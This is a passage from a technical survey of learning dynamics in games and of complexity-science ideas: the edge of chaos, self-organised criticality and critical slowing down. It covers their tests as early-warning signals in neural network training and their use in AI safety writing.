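where a is approximately the total traffic times the drivers' learning rate. The derivative of this map at b is 1 − ab(1 − b), so the equilibrium is linearly stable if a is below 2/(b(1 − b)), or about 8.3 for b = 0.4. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics*, note that below this limit every mixed starting state converges to the equilibrium, and above it the equilibrium repels. For b = 0.4, increasing a further leads to chaos through period doubling.

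Convergence fails here because the step size is too large. Reducing a below the limit restores convergence, whereas no step size does so in the game on xy. Delays grow with traffic, so the effective step does too, and doubling the traffic roughly halves the highest stable learning rate.

These results assume that all drivers learn identically. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) allows any number of types of driver, each with its own learning rate and initial preference. It proves that fast learning still leads to chaos when the two roads have different costs.

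In *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events*, Metaxas and Sapsis (2026) give drivers a memory of how risky one road seems, which adds a second state variable. The system can then rotate around the equilibrium, which was impossible with one variable. For some parameters, the equilibrium is stable but coexists with a chaotic attractor.

### Why no simple rule always reaches equilibrium

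Better learning rules cannot solve the problem completely. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) studied what they call uncoupled rules, in which each player's adjustment depends on everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoffs, but not on others' payoffs. Gradient steps and experience-weighted attraction are both uncoupled. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that no smooth uncoupled flow reaches a stable Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium.

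One version of the proof uses three players with two moves each. Player 1 wants to choose differently from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, everyone plays each move with probability ½.

If player 3's payoffs change slightly, player 1's equilibrium probability shifts to some nearby value y and the others stay at ½. This is because player 3 must be indifferent between the two moves at equilibrium, and this indifference fixes player 1's probability. A rule that always finds the equilibrium must be at rest at (y, ½, ½) in the new game. But player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must also keep player 1 at rest at (y, ½, ½) in the original game.

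This holds for every y near ½, so player 1's velocity does not change with player 1's own probability, and the first diagonal entry of the Jacobian is zero. By the same argument, the other two diagonal entries are also zero. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, which is zero here, so they cannot all have negative real parts and the equilibrium is not stable in the required sense.

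Some uncoupled rules do converge in particular games, such as two-player zero-sum games. Randomness and memory also help. In Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can almost surely reach an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, if the game has one.

If players may use each other's payoffs, the obstacle appears to be computation. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, proved a broader impossibility result that also covers coupled rules. However, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that it relies on an exceptional game and a strict definition of convergence. Without these, players can converge by choosing one equilibrium and moving straight toward it. But to find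 the direction, they must already have solved the game, which is believed to be intractable in general.

Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every rule that always converges has steps that are hard to compute, unless P = PPAD. They prove a weaker result about Lyapunov functions, which fall along every path until the path reaches equilibrium. If a rule's steps are easy to compute, any Lyapunov function for it must be hard to compute, unless PPAD is contained in PLS.

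Learners that don't reach equilibrium may still settle into a predictable pattern. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a game in which players who always respond best to their opponents' past play approach a cycle of six outcomes instead of converging. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) proves that cycles of this kind are stable under two standard learning dynamics whenever no player has a profitable move that leads out of the cycle.

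### Remedies and their limits

In the game on xy, each player responds to where the other was, so looking ahead helps. The extragradient method, which *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019) traces to Korpelevich in 1976, begins with a trial step by both players. They compute their gradients at the trial point, return to the starting point and take the real step with those gradients:

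x → (1 − η²)x − ηy
y → (1 − η²)y + ηx

The η² terms pull both players toward the equilibrium. Each step multiplies the distance by √(1 − η² + η⁴), which is below 1 for η below 1. At η = 0.1, the distance shrinks by a factor of about 145 in 1,000 steps, the same factor by which plain steps increase it.

Extragradient computes two gradients per step. Optimistic updates need only one, because they use the previous gradient to predict the next:

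x → x − 2ηy + ηy′
y → y + 2ηx − ηx′

where x′ and y′ are the previous values. At η = 0.1, the distance eventually shrinks about 160-fold per 1,000 steps, and the method converges for η below 1/√3, or about 0.58. Azizian, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2019), in *A Tight and Unified Analysis of Gradient-Based Methods*, prove fast convergence of extragradient for games that range from purely rotating ones like this to those with strong curvature in each player's own loss.

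These methods are less reliable when the players' interests are not opposed. *Optimistic Gradient Descent Ascent in Zero-Sum and General-Sum Bilinear Games* (De Montbrun and Renault, 2022) identifies a class of games in which optimistic updates either converge to a Nash equilibrium or fail to converge while both players' payoffs grow without bound. An optimistic version of multiplicative weights can be chaotic even in games with a common potential, according to earlier work cited in *Unpredictable Dynamics in Congestion Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2022).

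Memory loss damps the accumulated scores that drive chaos in random games. The 2022 paper also tests memory loss in the two-road game. With b = 0.4 and no memory loss, raising a leads to chaos. With a memory loss of 0.25, chaos starts only at a much larger a. With a memory loss of 0.5, the worst outcome is a cycle of period two.

This predictability has two drawbacks. The fixed point is no longer the Nash equilibrium. With a memory loss of 0.5 and a = 5, for example, the share on the first road settles at about 0.43 instead of 0.40. The fixed point also becomes unstable at a lower value of a, about 6.1 instead of 8.3. Forgetting pulls the drivers toward an even split, which adds damping and improves stability in a flow, but in a map this pull makes each correction larger, so the drivers overshoot at a lower a.

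Another approach is to let the players keep moving and average their positions over time. In the continuous game on xy, the average position tends to the equilibrium even though the players circle it. Averaging does not work for simultaneous steps, because the distance from equilibrium grows too quickly. At η = 0.1, the average position over 1,000 steps is about 1.4 times as far from equilibrium as the starting point, and over 2,000 steps it is about 105 times as far.

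In the congestion game, the average share of drivers on each road converges to its equilibrium value even during chaos, but the average total delay does not. With identical roads and a ≈ 9.24, the share on the first road alternates between 20% and 80%. The average is 50%, as at equilibrium, but total delay is 36% higher because most drivers are always on the more crowded road. In their 2025 paper, Bielawski and colleagues prove that failure to settle raises the average total delay in general. The 2026 paper gives a method for calculating such averages despite the chaos. It also describes settings with two attractors, such as a = 26 and b = 0.3868, where one starting state leads to a cycle of period four and another to a cycle of period six. The average share is the same for both, but other averages can depend on the starting state.

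Another option is to aim for a weaker kind of equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared signal, such as a traffic light, recommends a move to each player, and no player gains by disobeying if the others obey. Hart and Mas-Colell note that some uncoupled rules do converge to correlated equilibria, and suggest that either the equilibrium or the learning rule must involve coordination.

A related guarantee covers learners with vanishing regret, meaning that in the long run no single fixed move would have given them a noticeably better average payoff. Their average joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, a still larger set in which players must decide whether to follow the signal before seeing it. Multiplicative weights has vanishing regret if its learning rate shrinks over time, but its regret can stay large if the rate is fixed. The guarantee applies only to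 average play, so the players' current strategies may keep changing.

### Language models as players

Language models that interact through text choose moves by reasoning about past rounds, so the theorems about fixed update rules do not directly apply. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) reviews earlier experiments and reports that agents guided only by prompts struggle to reach stable outcomes, especially when the equilibrium requires randomising. In matching pennies, for example, any regularity in an agent's choices gives its opponent a reason to change strategy.

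*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) gives conditions under which AI agents eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium of a repeated game without extra training. The agents must update their beliefs about their opponents from past play, and their responses to those beliefs must become optimal over time. This result is compatible with Hart and Mas-Colell's 2003 theorem because the theorem covers smooth rules that depend only on the current state, whereas these agents use the whole history. The experiments cover five repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in symmetric self-play. They do not test populations of different models, which may learn at different speeds and misjudge one another.

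## What complexity science adds, and how far its claims hold

Complexity science studies how organised large-scale behaviour can arise from many simple components that each interact with only a few others. Researchers in the field look for laws that hold across very different systems, such as ecosystems, brains and markets. Several of their best-known proposals concern the boundary between stable and unstable behaviour. The researchers expect computation to be richest at this boundary, and they expect a system there to show measurable signs of an approaching change.

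### Computation at the edge of chaos

The idea of an edge of chaos comes mainly from cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that all update together by one fixed rule. Suppose each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and its next value depends on its own value and those of three neighbours on each side. A rule is then a table with 2⁷ = 128 entries. Christopher Langton described each rule by a number λ, the share of entries equal to 1. As λ rises from 0 towards ½, typical rules first settle, then cycle, then produce long-lived irregular patterns, and finally look chaotic. Langton argued that computation needs memory and long-distance communication, and that rules near the transition to chaos are most likely to provide both.

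Norman Packard tested this by evolving rules for a task in which the row had to end up all 1s if more than half its cells started as 1, and all 0s otherwise. Each cell's update depends on at most seven cells, so information has to cross the whole row. About 66% of the evolved rules had λ in bands around the two transitions to chaos, near 0.25 and 0.80. Packard concluded that evolution favours rules at the edge of chaos.

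Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993) repeated the experiment in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* and got a very different result. Their *Dynamics, Computation, and the "Edge of Chaos"* reports that only 5 of 3,000 evolved rules fell in Packard's bands. The rest clustered around 0.43 and 0.57.

The task favours λ values near ½ because it treats 0s and 1s alike. A rule with a much lower λ tends to remove 1s even when they are in the majority, so it can misclassify the row. Mutation also tends to move λ towards ½. If a quarter of a rule's entries are 1s, a random change turns a 0 into a 1 three times out of four. Mitchell and colleagues suspect that Packard's clusters came from extra sources of randomness in his algorithm, such as the regular injection of new random rules.

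Their result removes the only published experimental evidence linking λ to computational ability, but it does not refute the general hypothesis. It also shows that one task cannot settle whether the hypothesis is true, because each task needs its own range of λ. Rules with the same λ can also behave very differently. The evidence is better for the logistic map, where Crutchfield and Young found that the sequence of iterates becomes abruptly more complex, in the sense of computation theory, at the onset of chaos.

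### Chaos in random networks and the choice of initial weights

Random neural networks have a more precisely defined boundary. Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers (1988) studied N units that follow

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ tanh(xⱼ)

with random weights of mean zero and standard deviation g/√N. Near x = 0 the tanh function is almost linear, so May's criterion applies, and this silent state is stable if g is below 1. Above 1, they showed that an infinitely large network becomes chaotic immediately. A finite network can pass through other equilibria and cycles first.

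Their calculation assumes that the inputs to each unit are statistically independent. Albers and colleagues point out that this assumption does not hold for their own networks, which feed past outputs back in as inputs. Those networks nevertheless also become chaotic in high dimensions.

In a deep network, the layers take the place of time. Poole and co-authors (2016) and Schoenholz and co-authors (2017) followed two similar inputs through many wide layers with random weights. Each layer multiplies the squared distance between them by

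χ = σ² × (average squared slope of the activation function)

where σ²/N is the variance of the weights and N is the width. On the way back, each layer multiplies the squared length of the gradient by the same factor. At χ = 0.9, 100 layers shrink it to about 0.003% of its original value, and at χ = 1.1 they multiply it by almost 14,000. Very deep networks of this kind therefore train well only if χ starts close to 1.

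A ReLU has slope 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so the average squared slope is ½ and the critical weight variance is 2/N. Kaiming He and co-authors had already derived this value in 2015 by requiring signals to keep the same size from layer to layer. They used it to train a 30-layer network that had stalled with half that variance. Half the variance would halve the squared gradient at each layer, shrinking it about a billionfold over 30 layers. Xiao and co-authors (2018) later used critical initial weights to train a 10,000-layer convolutional network.

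This is the most useful result from the edge-of-chaos idea, but it concerns only whether signals persist through the layers, not whether a trained network computes best at the boundary. Shortcut connections and normalisation also make modern networks less sensitive to the initial variance, and training moves the weights away from that variance. Farid found that training makes each layer of the Pythia language models stretch small perturbations more, while the directions that successive layers stretch become less aligned. The edge of stability is a different notion, which concerns how the weights move during training.

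### Self-organised criticality

A random network is at its critical point only if someone chooses the right weights. Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld proposed in 1987 that some systems reach a critical point by themselves, and called this self-organised criticality.

In an idealised sandpile, grains drop one at a time onto random cells of a grid. A cell with four grains topples and sends one to each neighbour, which may then topple too, creating an avalanche. Grains leave only at the edge. Avalanches are small when the pile is low, so grains accumulate until larger avalanches carry them over the edge. The pile settles at an average of about 2.1 grains per cell. Avalanches then occur at all sizes up to a limit set by the grid, and their frequency falls roughly as a power of their size.

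We can calculate the average size of an avalanche from the balance of grains. In the long run, one grain must leave the grid for each grain added, and the number of random steps a grain needs to reach the edge is proportional to the square of the grid's width. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells, each added grain causes about 350 topplings on average. Doubling the width quadruples this number, so the average grows without limit as the grid gets larger.

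The model contains some hidden tuning, because it adds each new grain only after the last avalanche has finished. Real piles do not always behave like the model. Jaeger, Liu and Nagel (1989) found that large avalanches in sand came at fairly regular intervals and did not follow a power law. Frette and co-authors (1996) found a power law in piles of rice, but only with long grains, which slide less easily.

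Much of the evidence for self-organised criticality elsewhere consists of apparent power laws in data. A straight line on a logarithmic plot is weak evidence of one, since other distributions look almost straight over a limited range. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2009) tested 24 datasets that researchers had described as power laws and ruled out a pure power law for seven, including earthquakes and forest fires, two standard examples of self-organised criticality. Their results do not exclude a power law with an upper cut-off, which a finite sandpile would also have.

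A genuine power law can also arise without any critical point. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and grows as e^(at), with a constant chance b per unit of time that it stops growing. The share of cases that end above x is then x^(−b/a).

Both objections matter for recent work on grokking, the delayed jump in a network's accuracy on new examples. Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, attributes it to self-organised criticality. One of Wang's tasks is XOR, which has only four possible inputs. The network trains on all four, so the abrupt change there is not delayed generalisation, as Wang acknowledges. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) argues, from how gradient avalanches grow with network size, that grokking may be a temporary critical regime. But if training only passes through a critical point, the change is closer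 to an ordinary phase transition. Self-organisation requires a mechanism that brings the system back to the critical point, as the balance of grains does in the sandpile.

### Critical slowing down

As a system approaches some bifurcations, it recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances. A pendulum in molasses under a constant torque recovers at a rate of √(1 − T²) near its stable equilibrium, where T is the torque as a fraction of the largest that gravity can exert. The rate is 1 without torque, 0.44 at T = 0.9 and 0.14 at T = 0.99. It reaches zero at T = 1, when the stable and unstable equilibria merge.

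Often we cannot push the system to see how fast it recovers, but random noise pushes it all the time. The simplest model is a first-order autoregressive process,

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise

where x is the displacement from equilibrium and the noise is independent at each step, with variance s². The number a is the eigenvalue of the linearised map, and it is also the autocorrelation, the correlation between successive values. In the long run the variance V of x must stay the same from one step to the next, so V = a²V + s², which gives V = s²/(1 − a²). Both the variance and the autocorrelation therefore rise as a approaches 1.

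| Autocorrelation a | Variance as a multiple of s² | Steps for a disturbance to halve | Typical error of a variance estimated from 1,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1 | 6% |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 7 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 50 | 69 | 45% |

The last column shows that the signal gets harder to measure as it gets stronger, because successive values near the bifurcation are so similar that each adds little new information.

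As a system approaches a period doubling, a approaches −1. The variance still rises, because it depends on a², but the autocorrelation falls. The same happens in gradient descent at a minimum as the step size approaches the stability limit, so a monitor that checks only for rising autocorrelation would miss the approaching instability. *Predicting the onset of period-doubling bifurcations via dominant eigenvalue extracted from autocorrelation* (2026) estimates the eigenvalue itself. In three theoretical models, this estimate was better than the variance at distinguishing series that were approaching a period doubling from series that were not.

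### False alarms and transitions without warning

Both indicators can rise while stability stays the same. Stronger noise raises the variance, and *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) notes that changes in correlated noise can raise both indicators in a purely linear system. The variance can also fall before a real bifurcation if the outside noise weakens. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) therefore recommends checking that both indicators show the same trend.

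Choosing the cases after the fact also inflates the apparent success rate. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated populations that were not approaching a bifurcation and selected the ones that collapsed by chance. These often showed rising indicators before collapse, because runs that drifted steadily away from equilibrium were more likely to be selected. A fair test also needs runs that did not collapse.

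Some transitions happen without this kind of warning. In the Amazon model, the forest's recovery rate stays at 0.8 until the critical cover reaches the equilibrium, and then the forest dies out. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) describes two more general cases, one in which noise pushes a system out of its basin and one in which conditions change too fast for the system to follow.

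The second case can occur while the equilibrium stays equally stable. For every fixed p, the system dx/dt = (x + p)² − 1 has a stable equilibrium at x = −p − 1 with recovery rate 2. If p rises at speed r, then y = x + p follows dy/dt = y² − 1 + r. When r is above 1, the right-hand side is always positive, so x fails to track the moving equilibrium and grows without bound.

In noise-driven escape, the typical wait grows exponentially with the barrier height divided by the noise strength (the Arrhenius law). *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes this mechanism for grokking, based on a simplified network in which the logarithm of the wait is proportional to the batch size divided by the learning rate. Doubling the batch size would then increase a wait of 1,000 steps to about a million. If this account is right, we should not expect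 critical slowing down before grokking.

In a system with many variables, an indicator responds only if the quantity we record changes along the direction that is losing stability. *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) concludes that no single number can serve as a universal warning signal, because the result depends on the observed quantity and the kind of disturbance.

Recent tests of critical slowing down as an early warning have been discouraging. In idealised simulations of honey bee colonies, *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) found that a significant signal took about 1,600 days of data to emerge, much longer than a colony typically lives. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) compared six indicators before icing with the same indicators at control times and found no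 consistent slowing down, although the preceding weather did give a warning.

### Tests on neural network training

The most direct test so far concerns loss spikes. Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026), in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 97. They chose warning rules on one set of runs and tested them on other runs, which contained 23 spikes. One rule gave a warning when the logarithm of the loss had low roughness, defined as the standard deviation of its step-to-step changes divided by its overall standard deviation. This rule gave advance warning of all 23 spikes, with 2.44 false alarms per 10,000 updates.

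For a first-order autoregressive process with autocorrelation a, roughness equals √(2(1 − a)), so it falls from 1 to 0.14 as a rises from 0.5 to 0.99. The result is therefore compatible with critical slowing down, but a steady trend in the loss also lowers the roughness. A rule based only on the minimum recent loss also caught all 23 spikes, with slightly fewer false alarms, so the spikes may be predictable for a reason unrelated to recovery from disturbances.

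Across the 16 test runs, which lasted up to 8,000 updates each, there was roughly one false alarm for every real spike. The test runs used the same four training configurations as the runs that set the thresholds, so the thresholds might not work with others.

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, tested a signal based on curvature. Xu took a step on minibatch A and then one on minibatch B, repeated this in the opposite order, and measured the distance between the two results. This distance, scaled by the lengths of the steps, rose at least tenfold before 11 of 12 grokking transitions on a task of translating commands into actions.

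The signal is a poor guide to when a network will generalise. In two runs at the same learning rate, the gap crossed the threshold at step 1,500, but one network generalised at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. Xu reports that the warning time follows a power law in the time of generalisation. However, the crossing usually came so early that the warning time almost equalled the time of generalisation, which makes a close fit nearly automatic. In Xu's earlier work, curvature also grew 30- to 50-fold in networks that never generalised, so a rise alone does not show that grokking is coming.

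A precursor specific to one ability has worked better. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) used five Pythia models to fit a formula for when induction heads form, then predicted the timing in six others with the same constants. All six predictions were within 25% of the true time, with a median error of 5%. A version that used only a single attention score, measured 0.36% of the way through training, had a median error of about 13%.

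It is unclear how many abilities have such a precursor, and the six test models were closely related to the first five. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that abilities appear randomly in Pythia models, depending on the initial weights and the training step.

Other signals do not behave as critical slowing down predicts, with variance rising before a transition. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, advises engineers to watch for a collapse in the variance of rewards, and says most failing runs show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the average reward drops. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) finds that the earliest sign is often a growing mismatch between the probabilities that the training software and the text-generating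 software compute for the same model.

Even a peak in variance at the point of a supposed phase transition can have a simple explanation. *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) presents peaks in the variance of a model's solution length as evidence of a phase transition, and also notes that they occur while the model mixes failing and successful strategies. Any gradual switch between two outcomes also produces a peak in variance. If a model succeeds with probability p, the variance of its score is p(1 − p), which peaks at p = ½ however slowly p rises.

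### Steering a chaotic system

A chaotic attractor typically contains infinitely many unstable cycles, and a trajectory eventually comes close to each of them. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) showed that we can therefore control the system by waiting until it approaches the cycle we want, then holding it there with tiny changes to a parameter.

The logistic map x → μx(1 − x) is chaotic at μ = 3.9 and has an unstable equilibrium at about 0.744. A small displacement δ from this point becomes −1.9δ at the next step. Raising μ by m for one step raises the next iterate by about 0.19m, so m = 10δ cancels the displacement. If μ can change by at most 0.05, the correction works only when the iterate is within 0.005 of the equilibrium. The iterate takes roughly a hundred steps to get that close, and halving the allowed change doubles the wait. Afterwards, only noise makes further corrections necessary.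 Ditto, Rauseo and Spano used the method in the same year to hold a vibrating magnetic ribbon on a chosen cycle.

Waiting for the system to come close to the target becomes impractical in many dimensions. A trajectory on an attractor of dimension D spends about ε^D of its time within a small relative distance ε of a given point. Albers and colleagues found that the attractors of their networks had about half as many dimensions as the state space, or 32 for a network with a 64-dimensional state. Coming within a tenth of the attractor's width of a target would then take about 10³² steps. The controller would also have to stabilise about 16 unstable directions at once, and doing so through one parameter requires the kind of precision that Sun and Motter's simulations could not achieve. Later methods steer the system toward the target instead of waiting, but they need an accurate model of its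 motion.

Farid studied the opposite problem, a loop that is too stable, in GPT-2, which sometimes repeats the same phrase over and over. The chance of escaping the loop follows the Arrhenius law, where the noise is the sampling temperature, which sets how randomly the model chooses words. Three controllers based on this law removed exact repetitions, but none produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature. Farid attributes this to the controllers changing only the randomness, which leaves the repeated phrase in the model's context.

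### Complexity science in AI safety

Writers on AI safety mostly use complexity science as a source of general lessons. In the textbook chapter *Complex Systems*, Hendrycks (2024) classes AI systems and the societies that use them as complex systems, and argues that studying the components separately is not enough and that interventions often have unintended side effects. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) applies similar ideas to regulation, emphasising cascades and rare but severe outcomes.

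These are analogies with other complex systems, not measurements of AI, and a regulator cannot learn from them how likely a cascade is or what would trigger it. The warning about separate components also has exceptions. In the study of random emergence in Pythia models, changing the signals in a few attention heads could bring out an ability before it appeared naturally.

*Early warning signals for capabilities during training* proposes monitoring a model the way engineers monitor a nuclear reactor vessel, whose steel grows brittle under radiation. Engineers regularly measure the steel's toughness and know the limit at which they must act. Nobody yet has an equivalent quantity or limit for most dangerous capabilities. The formation of induction heads is the closest example so far.

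Another essay, *Large language models and the critical brain hypothesis*, compares grokking with critical slowing down and describes its own approach as speculative. However, a long delay is not evidence of slow recovery, because leaving a saddle point or escaping by chance can also take a long time.

A system is structurally stable if small changes to its rule do not qualitatively change its behaviour. One proposal from an online alignment forum is to test training procedures for a similar property by slightly varying their starting data or settings and checking whether the resulting models still behave alike. This would be a real measurement, and it might be needed because Yang and Park's 278 transformers had nearly equal losses but differed greatly in how well they generalised. But a procedure that produces the same harmful behaviour every time would also pass the test.
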